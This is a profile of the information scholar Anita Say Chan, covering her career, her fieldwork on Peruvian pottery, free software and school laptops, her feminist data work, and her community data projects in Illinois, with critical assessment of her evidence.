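# The Career and Scholarship of Anita Say Chan

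## Who is Anita Say Chan, and what posts has she held?

Anita Say Chan studies how digital technology and data affect people who live far from the companies that design them. Since 2026 she has chaired the Department of Information and Library Science in Indiana University Bloomington's Luddy School of Informatics, Computing, and Engineering. She spent most of her career at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and remains an affiliate professor there. She has written two books. *Networking Peripheries* (2014) is about digital development in Peru. *Predatory Data* (2025) links today's data industry to eugenics, a movement that sought to "improve" populations by controlling who reproduced and who immigrated, and that was strongest in the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

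Chan's job title differs across websites. Several Illinois departments still list her as an associate professor, a rank she left in 2025, and the University of Michigan's Ford School introduced her as an Illinois professor for a 2026 event. The newest biography, *Anita Say Chan* from the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences, lists her at Indiana.

Her field is science and technology studies (STS), which examines how science, technology and society shape one another. STS scholars borrow methods from history, anthropology and sociology. If they studied a new school laptop, they would ask whether it raised test scores, but also who designed it, what kind of classroom the designers had in mind, and what teachers did with it.

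Chan's recent posts have been in schools of information, or "iSchools", many of which grew out of schools for librarians. Researchers there study how people create, organise, find and use information in archives, databases and social networks, so an anthropologist of technology like Chan can fit in. The Illinois iSchool's *2021-2022 Research Highlights* lists degrees in library science, information management, data science and bioinformatics, along with a licence for school librarians.

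### Journalism and the Slashdot thesis

Chan earned a bachelor's degree in journalism and women's studies from New York University in 1998. Before entering academia, she worked in print and broadcast journalism. According to the University of Illinois, her writing appeared in publications including *The Village Voice*, *The Star-Ledger* and *A. Magazine*.

Her first substantial piece of research was also about news. For a master's degree in Comparative Media Studies at MIT, which she finished in 2002, she studied Slashdot, a technology website whose readers sent in most of the stories and argued about them in the comments. MIT's archive lists the thesis under the name Anita J. Chan.

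*Collaborative News Networks* (Chan, 2002) opens with an episode from October 1999. Johan Ingles-le Nobel, the editor of the defence journal *Jane's Intelligence Review*, posted an article on cyberterrorism planned for the next issue to Slashdot and asked readers what they thought. More than 250 replies came within hours, most of them hostile. One reader found the tone alarmist, and another complained that the author had dwelt on attacks against the power grid and missed disinformation and intelligence-gathering. Three days later Ingles-le Nobel dropped the article and promised a new one that would use the readers' suggestions. Journalists disagreed about whether he had behaved properly. The columnist Robert X. Cringely accused him of sanctioning censorship, while Andrew Leonard of *Salon* thought that Slashdot's readers were helping journalists to get the story right.

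Chan called a site of this kind a "collaborative news network". It has a very small editorial staff and often no parent newspaper, and a large, scattered and anonymous group of users supplies nearly all the content. She built on the work of Pablo Boczkowski, who had studied newspapers where professionals opened their websites to contributions from readers. On Slashdot the users were the main producers, both as sources and as critics, and Chan argued that this changed what counted as news. The discussion under an article became part of the news. Users disputed how much authority the editors should have, and they valued transparency and a declared point of view where a newsroom would have valued objectivity. They could also act together with effects well outside the site, as the *Jane's* episode had shown.

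She interviewed 20 users and the five editors who were active between autumn 2001 and spring 2002. She also watched people use the site at home and at work, and read through its archive. This evidence is good for understanding how the people involved saw what they were doing. It is much weaker for judging how typical those 20 users were of a readership in the thousands, and a study of one site could not establish how far the model would spread.

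The thesis shows an attitude that stayed with her. She thought it more useful to look at what users and editors did with online news technology than to assume that the technology would by itself either degrade public engagement or revive it, as she complained other writers tended to do.

### The doctorate at MIT

Chan also earned her PhD from MIT, in 2008, through HASTS, the university's doctoral program in History, Anthropology, and Science, Technology and Society. Students in the program may base their dissertations on archives, long fieldwork, or both. Chan went to Peru, and her dissertation, *The Promiscuity of Freedom* (2008), examines two projects of the Peruvian state, one promoting intellectual property rights among traditional artisans and the other promoting free software.

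Sherry Turkle, best known for her books on people's relationships with computers, supervised the dissertation. The other two committee members were Susan Silbey, a professor in MIT's anthropology department, and Joseph Dumit, who had supervised the Slashdot thesis and by 2008 directed science and technology studies at the University of California, Davis.

Two outside fellowships supported her dissertation. The US National Science Foundation paid for the fieldwork through its Graduate Research Fellowship. The Center for the Study of Law and Culture, at Columbia University's law school, gave her a pre-doctoral fellowship, and in her acknowledgements she thanked colleagues there for their advice, including the anthropologist Elizabeth Povinelli and the legal scholar Katherine Franke. A good part of the dissertation concerned intellectual property, and the Columbia fellowship put her among people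 who thought about law as a cultural matter.

Chan's method in Peru was ethnography, which means spending long periods alongside people to understand their world from the inside. In an interview with Lara Guzmán (2020), *#unsettle*, she resisted the suggestion that an ethnographer gathers stories and codes them as data, which she thought was closer to extraction. She argued that researchers should contribute something the community values on its own terms, and that communities do not necessarily care about journal articles. For example, she said the indigenous media activists she worked with in Puno, in the Peruvian Andes, cared less about her access to publishing as an MIT student than about whether she came back every year and helped with local work, such as organising a workshop or putting together photo exhibitions for rural schools.

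### From MIT to Illinois

After her doctorate, Chan held two postdoctoral fellowships, one with the Committee on Globalization and Social Change at the City University of New York (CUNY) Graduate Center and the other with Stanford University's Introduction to the Humanities, a programme of courses for first-year students. Her university biographies don't give the dates or order of these fellowships. When she gave a conference talk, *Fabricating Relations In Peru’s Digital Innovation Networks*, on 17 November 2011, the organisers listed her at the CUNY Graduate Center.

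Chan's biographies also omit the year she joined the College of Media at Illinois. She was already an assistant professor in its Department of Media and Cinema Studies when MIT posted a short biography of her, while her first book was still forthcoming. She may have moved to Illinois between late 2011 and 2014, or she may have joined the college earlier, since academics often take up a fellowship while on leave from a job they already have.

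Chan was an associate professor by March 2019, though the date of that promotion is not public either. That month, the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences announced her appointment in *Chan joins iSchool faculty*. The appointment was a joint one, and she kept her position in the College of Media, where she directed a research group called the Technocultures Lab. Chan said she joined because her research overlapped with the school's, particularly in STS, the study of innovation and infrastructure, and community-centred work on data. Allen Renear, the dean, said the school wanted her knowledge of developments outside the famous technology centres.

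A year later, she gave Lara Guzmán a blunter reason for teaching in such a place, saying that future data scientists rarely encounter feminist, anti-racist or decolonial approaches in the disciplines that qualify them. She called the gap "stunning". (Decolonial scholars challenge the habit of treating knowledge from Europe and the United States as the standard for everyone else.) She also thought that universities undervalue teaching because they reward publication, even though a semester-long class is one of the few settings where people can return to the same conversation for sixteen weeks. The University of Illinois College of Media's *Anita Say Chan* lists network cultures, STS, community data, and a course called AI + Democracy among the subjects she taught.

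### Fellowships at Illinois and beyond

Chan held a series of fellowships from 2017, at first on her own campus. According to the University of Illinois' *Anita Say Chan*, she was a faculty fellow of the Unit for Criticism and Interpretive Theory from 2017 to 2019, and in 2018–19 she also held a fellowship in a programme that trains humanities scholars in digital methods.

Chan held a Fiddler Innovation Faculty Fellowship from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, a computing research centre at Illinois. The fellowship is funded by a $2 million endowment that Jerry Fiddler and Melissa Alden gave to support digital research and education in the arts. It supported Chan's project to build interdisciplinary courses and a lab, the Community Data Clinic, where undergraduates from any subject could research and prototype what the School of Information Sciences called "social innovation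 projects" (*Chan receives Fiddler Innovation Faculty Fellowship*, 2020). Karrie Karahalios, a computer scientist, co-taught one of the courses, Community Innovation. The school announced the award for 2019–20, but Chan already held a Fiddler fellowship in March 2019 and the College of Media lists another for 2020–21, so the support seems to have lasted longer than the announced year.

In 2019–20 she was also a Faculty Fellow at Data & Society, a New York research institute that studies the social effects of automation and data-driven technology. Her aim was to study feminist data collectives in Latin America, groups that gather and use data outside the usual institutions. When the University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2019) announced the fellowship, Chan argued that algorithmic discrimination, disinformation and the loss of local news had made it urgent to look at how people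 handle data beyond the recognised centres of expertise. She found travelling between New York and central Illinois physically taxing, and credited a project manager, two graduate students and her collaborators with keeping the Community Data Clinic going while she was away. She stayed on as an affiliate in 2020–21.

In 2020–21, Chan was also Provost Fellow for International Affairs and Global Strategies. The provost is a university's chief academic officer, and Illinois uses these fellowships to give professors experience of running the campus. The School of Information Sciences wrote in *Chan to assist with global strategies as Provost Fellow* that she was to work with the vice provost, Reitu Mabokela, and an advisory committee on a global strategic plan for the university. Chan pointed out that one in four people on campus was international.

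The Fulbright is the only one of Chan's awards with a real gap in the record. The Fulbright Specialist Program, run by the US Department of State, sends American academics abroad for projects of two to six weeks. Chan's grant ran from January 2020 to January 2023, according to the University of Illinois College of Media's *Chan receives Fulbright Specialist grant*, and she planned to spend three weeks of May 2020 at Javeriana University in Bogotá, Colombia. There she would lecture on feminist data methods, lead a workshop on community data, and meet the staff of a new doctorate in communication, languages and information. The School of Information Sciences' *Chan receives Fulbright grant* (2020) quotes her as also aiming to deepen her research with networks that use data to confront feminicide (the killing of women because they are women) and online harassment.

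Then the pandemic halted most international travel. Data & Society's *Anita Say Chan* lists the visit for "this summer", and her College of Media biography, updated for 2020–21, still describes it as upcoming. *Fulbright Specialist Program Award*, in the university's research database, Illinois Experts, dates the award to 2021, which might reflect a postponed trip or only an administrative date. She won the award, but none of these sources confirms that she went to Bogotá under it.

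### Promotion and the move to Indiana

The University of California Press published Chan's *Predatory Data* in January 2025, as the School of Information Sciences reported in *Chan authors new book connecting eugenics and Big Tech* (2025). Her promotion to full professor took effect on 16 August 2025, according to the school's *Nine faculty receive new appointments*. She was then directing the Community Data Clinic and leading a research programme, the Just Infrastructures Initiative, with colleagues in engineering.

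Indiana University had opened its search for a department chair on 23 April 2025 with *Department Chair In Information and Library Science (Faculty)* (2025). It wanted a tenured full professor with experience of academic leadership, to start on 1 January 2026. Candidates also had to know how the American Library Association accredits degrees, because the department trains librarians. Chan may well have started on the advertised date, but Illinois gives only the year of her move.

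None of Chan's three degrees is in library science, but Indiana's department also works on artificial intelligence, data mining, archives and social informatics. Her work since the Slashdot thesis has been close to social informatics, the study of computing in its social setting.

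## What did she find in Peru?

Chan's dissertation, *The Promiscuity of Freedom*, examined two state projects in Peru, one for potters and the other for free software. She argued that the reformers in both projects offered people the chance to become modern, independent individuals as well as to earn more. In Chulucanas, the northern desert town where the potters lived, that offer helped a few workshops and set neighbours against one another. When she reworked the dissertation as *Networking Peripheries*, she added a third case about cheap laptops for schoolchildren.

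For a year and a half between 2006 and 2008, Chan followed people who wanted to sell the ceramics of Chulucanas abroad and people who did not want them to. The ministry of trade and tourism ran the project with INDECOPI, the state agency for competition and intellectual property. Both let her into their offices, and she travelled with their staff between Lima and the provinces. She also interviewed exporters and consultants, and attended a trade-fair workshop and a town festival. The potters were more guarded. Some owners of the largest workshops at first refused to speak to her at length, and others would talk only at home or on an empty road. For the software case, she got to know activists in groups such as the Peruvian Association of Free Software and LinuxChix Peru.

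### The potters of Chulucanas

Potters in Chulucanas traditionally beat clay into shape with a wooden paddle and a stone, then darken it in the smoke of burning mango leaves. A black finish can take eight rounds of smoking, and no two pots come out quite alike. The potters trace these methods to the Vicús and Tallán peoples, who lived in the region long before Columbus.

A denomination of origin is a legal title that reserves a place name, such as Champagne, for goods from that place. In mid-2006 Peru acquired the title for Chulucanas pottery, the first for any of its traditional crafts. Officials promised that it would make the pots recognisable to foreign buyers, bring workshops up to modern standards and protect the ancestral techniques.

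Modern standards conflicted with ancestral techniques. A local council would decide which workshops could use the name. Its head, Luiggi Castillo, also ran the ministry's ceramics technology centre, which had been urging potters to modernise. He told Chan that workshops would have to meet the council's technical norms, so a lifetime of making pots in the old way would not qualify anyone by itself.

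The craft had already changed a lot by then. In the 1990s the US Agency for International Development funded a $40 million project to revive Peru's rural economy after the war with the Shining Path, a Maoist guerrilla movement that, Chan notes, had barely reached the north. Sonia Céspedes, a sociologist working for the exporters' association, arrived in Chulucanas in 1995 and went door to door. She recalled that at most four potters agreed to take part at first. Her most unpopular advice was to cut the price of a $30 piece to $7, arguing that local clay was cheap and plentiful. Chan objected that the lower price implied potters were overpaid for their labour, while leaving room for the exporter's profit.

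An export company called ALLPA then introduced the electric potter's wheel and brought in men from other regions who knew how to use it. Workshops that had made a few dozen pieces a week could now make several hundred. Many potters were furious, and ALLPA's founder, Maria Carmen de la Fuente, remembered them cursing the "damned machine". Chan puts the first big order, from the American chain Pier One, at 12,000 pieces in one chapter of her dissertation and 20,000 in another. By the time of her fieldwork, ALLPA had a contract for 70,000.

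Many people did gain from this. The project's partners told Chan that it had created thousands of jobs and more than doubled Peru's craft exports, to $23 million, with Chulucanas supplying the largest share. The town's oldest potters' association grew from at most a dozen members in the early 1980s to more than 400. Segundo Carmen was unemployed when he joined the first modernised workshop, and he later opened his own. He went three nights in a row without sleep to finish an order for 16,000 pieces, and described it as a wonderful experience.

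The exporters did better than the potters, though, and the workshop owners did better than their workers. José Sosa, who owned a large workshop, admitted that his workers still earned five to seven dollars a day, the same as when export orders were less than a third of the size. Another owner, Luis Salas, said the going rate for polishing a piece by hand had fallen from three soles to one. He couldn't offer his workers holidays or insurance, felt bad about it, and was thinking of closing.

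A few months before the town held its festival for the new title, Pier One discovered that a shipment of "traditional" Chulucanas pottery was fake. Someone had painted the pots black instead of smoking them, and the paint came off on people's hands. Salas told Chan that exporters had encouraged him to add black paint, because smoke never gives a thousand pots the same shade. He neither confirmed nor denied the rumour that his workshop had taken part. The officials organising the festival didn't mention the affair to her and never condemned it in public. They later shortlisted six workshops for the title. None worked mainly by traditional methods, and local people linked three of them to the painted pots.

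Chan calls public displays of this kind "native stagings". At a conference in Lima in July 2007, she heard the national director of folk art, Madeline Burns, explain the requirements for making a "native product", and wondered how anyone could make something native that wasn't native already. The rumours about particular workshops are weak evidence of who painted the pots. The shortlist supports her argument better because it shows the state awarding a mark of tradition to workshops that had largely abandoned tradition.

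### What the gossip was about

Cesar Juárez, a potter in his thirties, learned the craft as a boy in his uncle's workshop, which was open to anyone interested. By the time he met Chan, some of his neighbours wouldn't let him in, in case he copied their designs. Others told her about price wars, stolen designs and sweatshop hours. Flavio Sosa, once among the town's most respected potters, had given up the craft, and said that bad clients had come to "prostitute ceramics".

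The word "promiscuity" in the dissertation's title comes from talk like this. Chan used it for business relations in which people have many partners and stay loyal only while it is profitable. An exporter could play workshops off against each other, and each potter had a reason to undercut his neighbour.

Exporters dismissed the stories as jealousy. Chan took them seriously, though not as a reliable record of events. In *Peru's Digital Futures* (2015), an interview with her former MIT teacher Henry Jenkins, she said that scholars of digital media tend to see rumour as false news or as bait for online traffic. In Chulucanas it was a way for people with little power to contest the official success story. She also noted that the rumours divided potters into loyal insiders and traitors, which deepened the distrust that the gossips complained about.

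Her account of the cause is less convincing. She told Jenkins that the family networks behind the craft were devastated "following the state's initiative to push intellectual property titlings". But in the dissertation, the price cuts, the potter's wheel and the first bitter quarrels date from the 1990s, about a decade before the title. The export trade seems to have caused most of the harm, and the title then favoured the workshops that had gained most from it. The council had only begun to choose workshops when Chan was writing, so she could not yet know the title's long-term effects.

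### Freedom as a reward

The dissertation opens with Hernando de Soto, a Peruvian economist who asked in *The Mystery of Capital* why capitalism succeeds in some countries and fails in others. Chan thought a better question was why people join market reforms that may well work against them.

Chan described what she found as a "neoliberal network". Neoliberal reformers favour free markets, private property and deregulation. On her account, they build alliances of officials, companies and ordinary citizens rather than simply imposing these policies, and they attract people with the promise of freedom and a modern life as much as money. Javier Escandón, a consultant who trained the potters for trade fairs, urged each of them to become a "person of potential" in a buyer's eyes. When the state paid some potters' travel costs to a fair in Lima, he objected that this was unfair competition.

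The network then rewards only those who are enterprising. De la Fuente told Chan that she wanted artisans to stop being artisans and become businessmen. Potters who failed would have only themselves to blame, because the reformers had given them the tools to succeed. Chan drew here on Nikolas Rose and other political theorists, who argue that modern governments rule people "through their freedom", by shaping what they want for themselves.

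This explains someone like Carmen rather well. Nobody had tricked him, and he loved the work.

Chan also used the French philosopher Michel Foucault's idea, from his lectures in the 1970s, of a modern form of power that can "make live" and "let die". A state with this power manages the health and productivity of its population, and it can withhold that care from people it considers worth less. Chan argued that neoliberal networks similarly divide citizens who once had equal standing, at least on paper, into the productive and the unproductive, and that freedom becomes a scarce reward. She returned to this concern about ranking people by their worth in her later book on data and eugenics.

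Foucault's language is too strong for the evidence from Chulucanas. Potters who stayed out of the big export contracts lost orders and standing, and some lost their faith in the craft. But Chan doesn't show that the state left them to die, and being outside the new system didn't always mean ruin, since Juárez still had foreign customers for pots he shaped by hand. Foucault's phrase works better as a warning about where such sorting can lead than as a description of what happened in the town.

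### A law written like software

Users of free software may read, change and share its code, whereas makers of proprietary software usually keep the code secret and sell licences. In December 2001 Edgar Villanueva, a congressman from a small mountain town, sponsored a bill that would have required Peru's government to use free software wherever a good enough program existed. Chan told the story of this bill, Proposition 1609, in *Coding Free Software, Coding Free States* (2004), an article she published as a doctoral student.

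The bill's first argument was that the state depended on software companies. They kept releasing new versions, so the state had to keep buying licences, run outdated programs or break the law. The bill cited a government study which estimated that 90% of the state's programs were pirated.

Microsoft's manager in Peru, Juan Alberto Gonzales, wrote to Villanueva in March 2002, warning of high switching costs and harm to the country's software industry. He also asked why free software needed a law if it was good enough to win customers.

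Villanueva asked Proposición, an activist network based in Córdoba, Argentina, for help. Its members had already drafted an Argentine bill on a mailing list, posting and criticising pieces of text much as programmers do with code. Together they wrote a 5,800-word reply that changed the argument. They now argued that the bill was about what the state owed its citizens, not about saving money. For example, if a tax office stores its records, which belong to the public, with a program whose code is secret, citizens can't check whether the program is secure. The records may also be at risk if the office can't afford the next licence.

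Chan was interested in how far this departed from the usual thinking about free software. Many advocates in richer countries wanted governments to stay neutral, because they expected good code to succeed on its merits. The Peruvian campaigners treated politics as something people could rewrite, like a program with bugs. They wanted a state that was strong enough to stand up to a foreign company and that let citizens inspect what it was doing.

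Volunteers translated the letter into more than a dozen languages, and a study funded by the European Commission based its advice to governments on the bill. The campaign did less well in Peru. In July 2002 President Alejandro Toledo met Bill Gates at Microsoft's headquarters and accepted a donation of $550,000. This led to speculation, which Chan reported without endorsing, that the two men had settled the bill's fate. In October 2005 Peru passed a law that required public bodies to consider free software under a rule of "technological neutrality". This was much weaker than requiring them to use it, and neutrality was roughly what the bill's critics had asked for. Chan's dissertation presents the law as a victory that the activists celebrated, but the law looks more like a compromise.

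All the interview quotations in the 2004 article come from one conversation with Federico Heinz, a co-founder of Proposición. The article is therefore useful for understanding the activists' reasoning, but a poor guide to what happened inside Congress or Microsoft. *Retiring the Network Spokesman* (Chan, 2007) covers a wider range of people. The press had made Villanueva a folk hero, and Chan wanted to show how many different people had built the campaign.

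The dissertation pairs this network with the one in Chulucanas. The exporters' network kept only its most productive members, while the software activists argued for wider participation in public decisions. The dissertation's abstract calls both projects "state-led", which fits the pottery project much better than the software one, because a congressman and volunteers fought for the software bill while the president accepted money from its chief opponent.

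### The laptops and digital universalism

The book keeps the dissertation's five main chapters in the same order, with small changes to their titles. Chan grouped the three chapters on pottery under "Neoliberal networks at the periphery" and the two on software under "Hacking at the periphery". She replaced the introduction, "Neoliberal Networks", with one on digital reform in Peru, and added a sixth chapter about the school laptops, "Digital interrupt: hacking universalism at the network's edge".

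One Laptop per Child launched from MIT in 2005 to get cheap laptops to children in poorer countries. Peru became its largest national partner and pledged to distribute nearly a million. When Jenkins asked what had gone wrong there, Chan said the designers had paid too little attention to the expertise of local people. Some designers knew almost nothing about the indigenous communities that would receive the laptops, or recent political conflicts in those areas. Years into the project, she had seen respected lead engineers arrive in rural villages expecting to pay by credit card.

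In Peru, Chan found people taking other approaches to technology in education. Her related article, *Beyond Technological Fundamentalism*, describes "hack labs", workshops where free software activists from cities and rural areas worked on these approaches with indigenous communities. In the Andes, indigenous-language activists, rural teachers and programmers collaborated on digital education projects.

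These cases support the book's main argument, which is against what Chan calls "digital universalism", the belief that a single digital future is taking shape in places like Silicon Valley and will eventually reach everyone else. She told Jenkins that the belief is wrong because many groups, including groups in supposedly marginal places, are making different digital futures. She also thought it was harmful because it makes the plans of a few companies look inevitable and hides their leaders' efforts to promote those plans in magazines, on conference stages and in private meetings with heads of government.

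The free software campaign is stronger evidence against digital universalism than Chan's figures on social media use. Latin American activists worked out their own account of what public software was for, and people elsewhere translated and borrowed it. Chan also pointed out that Jakarta sent more tweets than any other city in 2012, and that most users of Facebook and Twitter lived outside the United States. But people in Jakarta were using a Californian company's product, so a believer in digital universalism could cite the same figures.

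### What reviewers thought

Some of the early praise came from people who knew Chan. In Seeing Systems' *New Book Announcement* (2014), the anthropologist Christopher Kelty, whom she had thanked in her dissertation, called the book "outstanding". Jenkins, who had taught her, found her sceptical without being cynical. John Gilbey, who reviewed the book for *Nature*, valued its first-hand material and saw both respect and concern for the people in it.

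Joyojeet Pal of the University of Michigan wrote the most searching review, published in 2017 on the website of the anthropology journal *PoLAR*. He thought Chan plainly disliked neoliberal development but had still taken care to record people who disagreed with her, such as the Chulucanas residents who enjoyed the bustle of the export years. He also noticed an odd contrast between the pottery project, which tried to turn traditional knowledge into intellectual property, and the software activists, who were attacking intellectual property.

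His main complaint was that Chan had packed three books into one, leaving each case with less depth and saying too little about how the cases fitted together. He also wanted to hear from software engineers outside the activist groups, and from teachers and students who saw the laptops differently.

Chan had partly answered the first point two years earlier. She told Jenkins that Peruvian officials had cleverly stretched the idea of "knowledge work" to cover traditional craft as well as programming, which let them court both potters and hackers as partners in a plan for an information-age economy. This connects the pottery to the software but doesn't address the laptops. It also doesn't meet Pal's request for more teachers and students, whom the laptops were meant to help.

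## How did her research turn to data?

After *Networking Peripheries*, Chan turned from studying digital development in Peru to studying the data that companies and governments collect about people. She did much of the new work in Urbana and Champaign, the neighbouring cities around her university's campus. She kept her ties with Peru, where the Institute of Peruvian Studies published the book in Spanish in 2018, according to the University of Illinois.

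Chan's answers in a 2020 interview with Lara Guzmán and his colleague Natalie Kerby suggest how her research turned to data, although nobody asked her about the change directly. She had spent years in Peru watching outsiders, first One Laptop per Child and later Google, sell technology to public schools. They promised that the cloud would help to fix public education, although most rural schools lacked a reliable internet connection. She also saw Peruvian families trade personal data for small conveniences, as busy families in the United States do.

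Teaching seems to have turned Chan's work towards communities near her university. In her Community Data class, students had to use data from the surrounding area. Many had lived there for years, and some had trained as ethnographers, yet they had never paid attention to communities three blocks from campus. They assumed that fieldwork meant going far away. Chan told her interviewers that "the periphery is everywhere", which extends the argument of her first book. If a periphery is any place whose people designers overlook, it can be a poor neighbourhood in Illinois as well as a village in the Andes.

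### The Manifest-No and critical refusal

In August 2019 Marika Cifor of the University of Washington and Patricia Garcia of the University of Michigan held a feminist data studies workshop in Michigan. It produced the *Feminist Data Manifest-No*, which Chan co-wrote with the two organisers and seven others: T. L. Cowan, Jas Rault, Tonia Sutherland, Jennifer Rode, Anna Lauren Hoffmann, Niloufar Salehi and Lisa Nakamura. Cifor, Garcia and colleagues (2019) credit the organisers with leading the drafting but describe the first complete draft as collective work, so no single clause can safely be read as Chan's own statement of her views.

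The full text has 32 points, each pairing a refusal with a commitment. For example, the authors refuse the perpetual use of data about people, and commit to laying data "to rest" once it no longer serves the people it describes. They refuse research *about* minorities and commit to working with them, by consent and for mutual benefit. They also reject predictions that override a community's judgement.

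This pairing is the core of "critical refusal", the subject of a conference panel that Chan joined the following year. In *No: Critical Refusal as Feminist Data Practice* (2020), Garcia, Sutherland, Cifor, Chan, Lauren Klein, Catherine D'Ignazio and Salehi argued that harmful data practices deepen existing inequalities of gender, race, class, disability and citizenship. They proposed refusal as a way to see what separate struggles over data have in common. The University of Illinois School of Information Sciences (2020) announced that the panellists would read the Manifest-No together and then show how refusing could help people create alternatives.

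The "we" who refuse in the Manifest-No are researchers who also write as people whom data systems track. The Manifest-No recognises that many people can't refuse safely. Someone applying for welfare, for example, can hardly leave the form blank. The Manifest-No therefore calls for every online service to make "no" a real option, so that people can refuse without losing access.

In *The Feminist Data Manifest-NO* (Sutherland, Cifor and colleagues, 2023), Rault gave a good example of what people might build instead, a mobile app called Pollution Reporter. An Indigenous-led laboratory at the University of Toronto made the app, which helps people near the oil refineries of Sarnia, Ontario, connect health harms to particular pollutants and companies. Residents don't have to prove they are ill or submit to a study, and the app collects no data about its users.

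The Manifest-No is less helpful when its commitments conflict. Old records about a group may embarrass some of its members while helping others prove a past injustice, and the text doesn't explain who should decide whether to retire them. It is more useful as a list of questions to ask before a project than as rules for running one.

### The Community Data Clinic

Chan put much of this into practice through the Community Data Clinic, the Illinois lab she helped found, which was running by the 2019–20 academic year. Its early collaborators included Karrie Karahalios and Karen Rodriguez'G, and its partners included the Champaign County Mental Health Board, the Champaign County Community Coalition, and Cunningham Township, which provides social services. According to the lab, the Coalition worked with it to collect data and evaluate the Coalition's own initiatives. The lab also won a $50,000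 grant to address shortages of computers, internet hotspots and digital skills in the region.

One of the lab's projects concerned 211, a number that people in much of the United States can dial to find food, housing or mental health care. In Champaign County, the Mental Health Board and the charity United Way paid for the service, and an organisation in another city ran the call centre. The township and the lab wanted to know how to make the service's online directory more useful to people in a crisis.

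The pandemic made this urgent. The School of Information Sciences reported in *Community Data Clinic partners with Champaign County social services* (2020) that calls to 211 at the end of March were up 41% on the year before. Chan said the township's welfare rolls had grown by 300%. Danielle Chynoweth, the township supervisor, gave the example of a family that spends scarce time and money travelling to a food pantry, only to find it has recently closed. Two doctoral students, Jorge Rojas-Alvarez and Adrian Wong, supported the research.

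The result was a new website, *Champaign County Resources*, which lists more than 1,000 services in several languages and lets visitors share a listing or flag one that is wrong. The lab consulted 45 service providers, clients and other directories through workshops and demonstrations, according to the Community Data Clinic's *Champaign County Resources*. About 50 people joined a group that commented on the design and updated their own listings. Two partners, Chynoweth and Lynn Canfield, also presented the research with Rojas-Alvarez and Chan in a June 2022 talk listed by the Community Data Clinic.

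These figures show that local people took part, which was one of the project's aims, but not how many people used the site or whether anyone found help sooner. The original problem was outdated listings, and the new directory will become outdated too unless somebody keeps correcting it.

Chan also planned to take her community data work to Colombia, through a Fulbright workshop at Javeriana University. It was to include a "community data walk", in which participants would look for what Google Maps had left out. At least some of the plan seems to have gone ahead, perhaps online, since Chan prepared *Community Data Workshop / Data Genealogies in the AI Age* (2021) for Javeriana. It asks how people might handle data in ways that suit democratic institutions, given the spread of corporate and military "big data".

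In July 2026, after Chan had moved to Indiana, the Community Data Clinic's website was still online and described the lab's mission in the present tense. It is unclear who runs the lab now or whether it is taking on new projects.

### What did "solved" mean?

One of the lab's research projects began in February 2023, when the television station WCIA reported that police in Champaign had used automated licence plate readers to help "solve" 54 crimes. The readers are cameras that photograph passing cars, record the time and place, and check the plates against lists of wanted vehicles. Julie Pryde, who directed the local public health district, suggested asking what "solved" meant.

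In *Bridging Informational Divides*, Balasubramaniam, Belitz and Chan (2024) set out to answer her. Gowri Balasubramaniam and Clara Belitz, both doctoral students, contributed equally as lead authors. The project grew out of a 2022 course that Chamee Yang taught and public meetings in Urbana about whether to buy the cameras. According to the paper, Chan's role was to provide the long-standing relationships with community partners.

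The study's evidence was public records that the team obtained from the city, the county and the university. Champaign had rented 46 cameras from the company Flock Safety at $2,500 each per year, or about $115,000 a year. The county had another 12 and the university had 5. Police had justified the cameras as a way to reduce gun violence, so the team looked for gun crimes among the 54 cases.

Two researchers independently classified every case under Illinois criminal law and settled disagreements by discussion. They first removed 11 records that were unclear, duplicated another case or involved no crime, such as a welfare check. Another 12 were probably misdemeanours, and 17 were probably felonies without a gun. That left 14 gun-related felonies, of which 10 had led to an arrest or an arrest warrant. The team could find charges in only two.

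The drop from 54 to 14 is the strongest finding. It shows that the headline number said little about the problem the city had bought the cameras to address. In one case the police tracked a suspect's car after someone displayed a gun, but made no arrest because they lacked probable cause. (The paper dates this entry to March 2022, although its own guide has the first camera going up that May, so one of the dates must be wrong.)

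The figure of two charges is much weaker, because the team received the records in April 2023, when recent cases might still have been pending, and looked up outcomes on Google instead of requesting each case file. The study also can't show whether the cameras reduced gun violence, because it didn't compare shootings before and after they were installed or look at similar towns without them. Recovering a stolen car is useful police work even if it has nothing to do with guns.

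Balasubramaniam and colleagues also reported that the cameras were heavily concentrated in majority-Black neighbourhoods. They mapped the locations but left race and income data for later work, so readers can't yet tell how large the disparity is.

The team turned its findings into an illustrated guide for residents, covering the technology, the company and Champaign's experience. It used Canva, a simple online design tool, so that community partners could edit the guide. Partners had commented on drafts, but the team was still about to release the guide when it wrote the paper. Urbana's city council had by then voted against buying the cameras, after dozens of residents came to the public meetings, so the guide can't have influenced the vote.

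The paper appeared in alt.chi, a section of a major computing conference that, as the Community Data Clinic noted, invites "controversial, risk-taking, and boundary pushing research". It called open access "an antidote to obfuscation". This position is compatible with the Manifest-No, even though Rault warned that open data can look trustworthy while taking control away from Indigenous communities, because it matters whose records are opened. Residents who inspect police files are checking an institution with power over them, whereas a researcher who publishes a community's knowledge may be taking something from it. Requesting the files also carried unequal risks. Some team members were not US citizens, and the team explained that not everyone in the group could safely submit a request.

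### What universities owe the public on AI

In August 2024 Chan and twelve co-authors published *Artificial Intelligence, Social Responsibility, and the Roles of the University* in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computing professionals. They asked what universities could still contribute now that companies build far more powerful AI than university laboratories once did. Her co-authors were Bosch, Davis, Gutiérrez, He, Karahalios, Koyejo, Loui, Mendenhall, Sanfilippo, Tong, Varshney and Wang.

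They began with teaching, arguing that computer science students should learn how to reduce social bias in the systems they build, why a technical fix may fail, and how to limit the energy their models use. They said universities should also teach the public, through places such as libraries and museums. They admitted that there was little research on how to teach computing ethics and no agreement on what students should learn, so they asked education researchers to study both questions.

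Their main concern in research was consent. Someone who ticks a box on a shopping site rarely knows all the studies that might later use the data. University researchers usually answer to an ethics board, but few companies have one. The authors wanted academics and companies to build datasets for clearly stated purposes and to check them for bias. Their example was ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million labelled pictures. More than 300 papers had used it before researchers found that images of lighter-skinned people carried more pleasant labels.

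The section on community work is closest to Chan's own research and cites *Networking Peripheries* for its criticism of one-size-fits-all technology. The authors argued that marginalised communities have knowledge that AI designers need, and that universities should form lasting partnerships with them. They also wanted universities to give people affected by AI a say in how it is governed, alongside technical experts.

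Many of these proposals depend on how universities promote faculty. A young professor who spends two years building trust with a township may have fewer publications, so the authors asked universities to count such work as scholarship. This is a practical suggestion that universities could adopt without waiting for a company or a government. The authors were more optimistic in calling universities "relatively independent" of business interests, since they had just described how AI researchers must negotiate with companies for access to data.

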